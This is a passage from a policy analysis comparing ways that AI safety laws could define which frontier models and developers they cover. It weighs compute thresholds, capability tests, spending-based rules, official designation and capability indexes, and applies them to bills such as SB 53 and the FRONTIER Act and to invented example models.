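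Compute thresholds can also apply sooner than capability triggers. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, whereas OpenAI had to test Astra to learn that it might be Critical. If Astra's training passed 10^26 operations, which OpenAI has not disclosed, a regulator with a compute threshold could have asked about security months earlier.

On this record, capability triggers identified more of the models that worried their own developers than compute thresholds did, but later. They worked only at companies that had chosen to adopt them. DeepSeek-R1 fell below the compute threshold, and its developer announced no finding that would have set off a capability trigger. But DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download, so any government could test its capabilities.

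## Rules that combine compute, company size and capability

Compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, and capability tests can identify a dangerous model only after it has been trained. Most recent proposals therefore use more than one measure. Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report sorts the possible measures into four groups: facts about the developer, such as its headcount; the resources used to make a model, including training compute; the model's test results; and its impact, such as the number of people who use it.

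They recommend choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups should exempt companies by size, while a law meant to stop models from helping hackers should depend on tests of the models' hacking ability. AI safety laws usually have both aims, so a single measure is unlikely to serve both well.

### Compute first, then capability tests

Heim and Koessler proposed using compute to select models for testing and basing the safeguards on the results. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise against using training compute alone, and think it may work best as an easy first filter. The EU's rules come closest to this design, because a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can avoid the heavier duties by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

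The filter should be low so that few dangerous models go untested, but a lower filter means more tests. Lowering the filter from 10^25 to 10^23 operations would have meant testing about ten times as many models, according to Epoch AI's counts from mid-2025. That might be practical if the tests were short and automatic, but not if they included laboratory studies.

### Following the largest training run

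A frontier-relative threshold replaces the fixed number with a formula:

threshold = f × the largest training run so far

With f at 0.1, the value Kumar and Manning tested, an agency with a fixed staff could expect a fairly steady number of new models each year.

If a compute threshold is set relative to the largest models, it rises for everyone when one company trains a much larger model, and some models are no longer covered even though their abilities haven't changed. The EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" is better because it compares models by their abilities instead of their compute, but a dangerous model can still fall outside the rule once enough others have overtaken it.

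### Rules for companies

An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its size or spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for one in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested regulating companies that spend a very large amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development each year. They argued that many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole, including how it uses models internally and how well it protects its research, rather than from the properties of one model. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, since most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

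Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size. A small company can make an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves small by headcount. A size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would largely avoid covering companies like that, but it would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

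Revenue is a poorer measure than spending because a new laboratory can operate on investors' money for years. Under a revenue test alone, such a company could train one of the world's most capable models without being subject to the rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole", evidently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

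Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 adds financial tests, $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, to a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Because the financial tests exempt small firms, the compute threshold can be ten times lower than California's without reaching them. At the price projected earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $5.1 million:

$1 billion ÷ $5.1 million ≈ 196

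A company that meets the spending test could therefore pay for nearly 200 such runs a year. Almost any company of that size that trains its own general-purpose models will pass 10^25, so the proposal is close to an entity-based rule. The compute test mainly excludes companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models.

Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, because a competitive model now takes billions of dollars in capital. Both may be right, since a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford a compliance department. The more serious gap is that a firm with $50 million to spend could train a dangerous model and have no duties.

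### Designation by officials

Officials can also decide case by case which models a rule covers, as the European Commission can when a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with American bills, which tend to rely on high compute thresholds and tests of cost or revenue. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

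Designation can reach any model from any company, but officials must notice the model, gather evidence and defend their decision. American financial regulation shows how hard that can be. The Dodd-Frank Act created a council that could place large non-bank companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. The insurer MetLife sued and won in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other three. Some of them had shrunk or changed their business, so the list wasn't simply a failure, but a power is easy to weaken when officials must justify its use one company at a time.

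### A trigger based on a capability index

A law could instead set a minimum score on an index that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. It then assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With invented values of a = 0.1 and D = 150, a model at 170 should score about 88 per cent. Researchers fit all the values together, using models that have taken several of the same tests. When models master one test, a harder one can replace it on the same scale, and a legal threshold of, say, 150 would keep roughly the same meaning.

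A capability index captures gains from better data, reinforcement learning and distillation, but it measures general ability. A model built for biology might score poorly on mathematics and programming and still be able to design a pathogen. The score also depends on which tests the index includes, so a private organisation that chose them would have a lot of power over who is regulated.

A threshold on a capability index can also move with the frontier. For example, a rule could cover models that score within 7 points of the best model on Epoch AI's index. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, it would cover models less than about six months behind the best one. This rule, too, would stop covering older models that were still dangerous.

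### The federal bills

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July with cosponsors including Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in early September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

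The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two financial tiers. The amounts in the table are totals for the previous three years, including affiliated companies. The duties are as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
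| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published risk framework, a yearly outside audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It also praises the bill for closing the loophole for laboratories without revenue, but the bill closes it only in the lowest tier. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $3 billion in three years and sold nothing would have to file reports but would not need a risk framework or audit. Requiring either one would fix this, though it would also bring in companies with large revenues and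 little AI spending.

The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack on Hugging Face if either of the models involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Its provision for changing the thresholds is much weaker. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures but could not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires this official to set each figure so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking "algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute figure, as under the EU's Article 51. If the official found dangerous models below 10^26, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

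The same gap limits the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk only if it meets the bill's definition of a frontier model. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incidents, so California probably couldn't fill the gap by lowering its threshold.

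Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft from Obernolte's office, applies a $50 million revenue test even to its lowest tier. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the 10^26 threshold, but the change could take effect only through a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The threshold could therefore fall as well as rise, but either change would be as hard as passing a law.

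In September, Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill for models with "the most advanced capabilities". Drawing on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) describes the plan in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not published any text, so it was unclear how anyone would measure "most advanced".

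OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. When a capability rule lacks those details, whoever fills them in makes its most important decisions.

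### Four tests for a threshold

The table below compares the designs on the three tests that SB 53 sets for the Department of Technology: advance knowledge, simplicity and outside verification. These tests closely match three considerations in the California report, published three months before the law. None of them covers whether the definition identifies dangerous models, so the table adds a fourth test, whether the rule stays matched to risk without new legislation.

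| Design | Known in advance? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? | Stays matched to risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | The filter, yes; the full duties, no | Partly | Partly; tests need access to the model | Partly; efficient models slip below the filter |
| Frontier-relative threshold | Only if rivals disclose their largest runs | Simple formula, poor data | Rarely | No; it follows size |
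| Entity-based rule on AI spending | Yes | Mostly, once the law defines AI spending | Yes, with audited accounts | Partly; it misses small firms |
| Official designation | No | No | Yes, once officials publish it | Yes, if officials act |
| 10^25 operations plus company size (Anthropic) | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly; it misses small firms and, later, efficient models |
| Capability index | No, though developers can forecast it | Simple score, complex method | Yes, if outsiders can use the model | Partly; it follows general ability |
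| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No; officials can only raise the figures |

Designs that developers can plan around tend to do worse on the fourth test. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law is also limited in what it can require if developers find out late that it covers them. For example, a rule on how to choose training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applies.

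Compute is harder to verify than supporters of compute thresholds sometimes suggest. A company with its own data centres has no cloud provider to check its total, and for Anthropic's 2026 models the public has only a co-founder's statement. Capability tests are harder to design, but their results are easier to check because outsiders can repeat the tests on any model they can use.

### Three invented models

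Suppose that three companies train the following models:

- Alder takes 5 × 10^25 operations. Its training is very efficient, and it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Its developer earns $3 billion a year, spends $4 billion a year on AI research and has never trained a larger model.
- Birch takes 2 × 10^25 operations and can do nothing that dozens of other models can't. Its developer earns $20 million a year and spends $40 million on AI research.
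- Cedar takes 10^27 operations, making it the largest model so far, and has several dangerous abilities. Its developer earns $15 billion a year and spends $12 billion on AI research.

Suppose also that the largest earlier run used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, and that Alder scores 155, Birch 135 and Cedar 165 on a capability index.

| Design | Alder | Birch | Cedar | When the developer would know |
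|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 (SB 53 and the 2025 Senate bill) | No | No | Yes | Before training |
| Filter at 10^25, then tests | Yes | Tested, then released from further duties | Yes | Before training for the filter; after the tests for full duties |
| A tenth of the largest run | Yes, until Cedar is trained | No | Yes | Before training for Cedar; the others depend on rivals' figures |
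| $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Yes | No | Yes | Before training |
| Official designation | Only if officials notice it | No | Almost certainly | When officials decide |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | No | Yes | Before training |
| Index score of 150 | Yes | No | Yes | After the first full tests |
| Great American AI Act draft | No | No | Yes | Before training |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Yes, in the top tier | Before training |
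| Senate negotiators' draft | Probably | No | Yes | Unclear |

Every rule covers Cedar, so the choice between the rules depends on Alder and Birch. The rules that use 10^26 miss Alder, although it is dangerous and its developer could easily afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act would miss Alder even if its developer had also trained a model above 10^26, because the risk framework the Act requires applies only to a developer's frontier models.

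Before Cedar, the frontier-relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run, was 4.6 × 10^25 operations, so the rule covered Alder. Cedar raises the threshold to 10^26, and the rule no longer covers Alder, even though Alder can still help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's proposal and the spending rule classify all three models correctly, and under both, every developer can know before training whether its model is covered. They succeed partly because Alder belongs to a rich company. If Birch's developer had trained Alder, both rules would miss it. The filter and the index would still catch it, and officials could designate it.

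Anthropic's compute threshold also has a limited life. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time before a developer can reproduce Alder with 10^25 operations is

ln 5 ÷ ln g

That is about 18 months if g is 3, and a little over eight months if g is 10. After that, even a large company could train a model like Alder without being covered by Anthropic's proposal, as long as it trained nothing above the threshold; the spending rule would still apply to the company.

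### Predictability and discretion

Companies have good reasons to prefer a fixed threshold, because they plan large training runs months ahead and investors want to know which requirements a start-up will face. A rule that changes automatically, or whenever an official decides, makes those requirements harder to predict. It can also shift power from an elected legislature to an agency, or to the companies that run the tests.

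Even with a fixed threshold, firms can have trouble predicting whether a rule will cover them. A firm that was far below 10^25 operations in 2024 may now exceed that with an ordinary model, which was part of Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's bill.

Laws can make changes easier to foresee. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, with published reasons, and new thresholds can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. They apply only to later obligations. Six months' notice costs little in accuracy. The largest run grows about 2.1-fold in that time at Epoch AI's rate, and efficiency improves about 1.7-fold if g is 3. The gap between reviews matters more:

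two years plus 180 days: 3^2.5 ≈ 16

one year plus 180 days: 3^1.5 ≈ 5

By the time a revised threshold took effect under the two-year schedule, a given capability might need only a sixteenth of the compute it needed at the previous review. With the yearly reviews that Anthropic proposes, it would need about a fifth. But scheduling a review only ensures that someone makes a decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewer must consider whether to raise the threshold, which leaves out the more useful option of lowering it.

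A published formula would remove most of the discretion. Suppose that an agency announced each January that the threshold from July would be a tenth of the largest run completed by the end of the previous year. Developers would have six months' notice, and the figure would then hold for a year. By the end of that year it would rest on data 18 months old:

4.6^1.5 ≈ 10

The largest training run would have grown about tenfold, so a threshold meant to be a tenth of its size would be only about a hundredth. The formula also needs totals that companies now keep secret. A law could require developers to report them in confidence, but then rivals would have to trust an official calculation they couldn't check.

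Courts and procedures can limit officials' discretion. Under one option Anthropic sets out, an agency could act only on a list of specific violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and would have to go to court for a remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer challenges it. These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders but do less to settle which companies a law covers.

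Rules should also limit companies' discretion to decide whether they are covered. A New York City law on hiring software lets employers judge whether their systems fall under it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 had posted the required audits. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them. A capability trigger would have the same weakness if each developer chose its own tests and interpreted the results.

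The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors partly address this problem. They must show how their methods will keep up with changes in AI development, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of any assessor whose methods become obsolete. Testing can therefore adapt even though the compute threshold can't fall. But only the largest developers need a licensed assessor, and they choose and hire their own. Anthropic warns that companies may look for the most lenient assessor, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. According to Stan, the main dispute in the Senate talks is also about who runs the safety tests, and Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.
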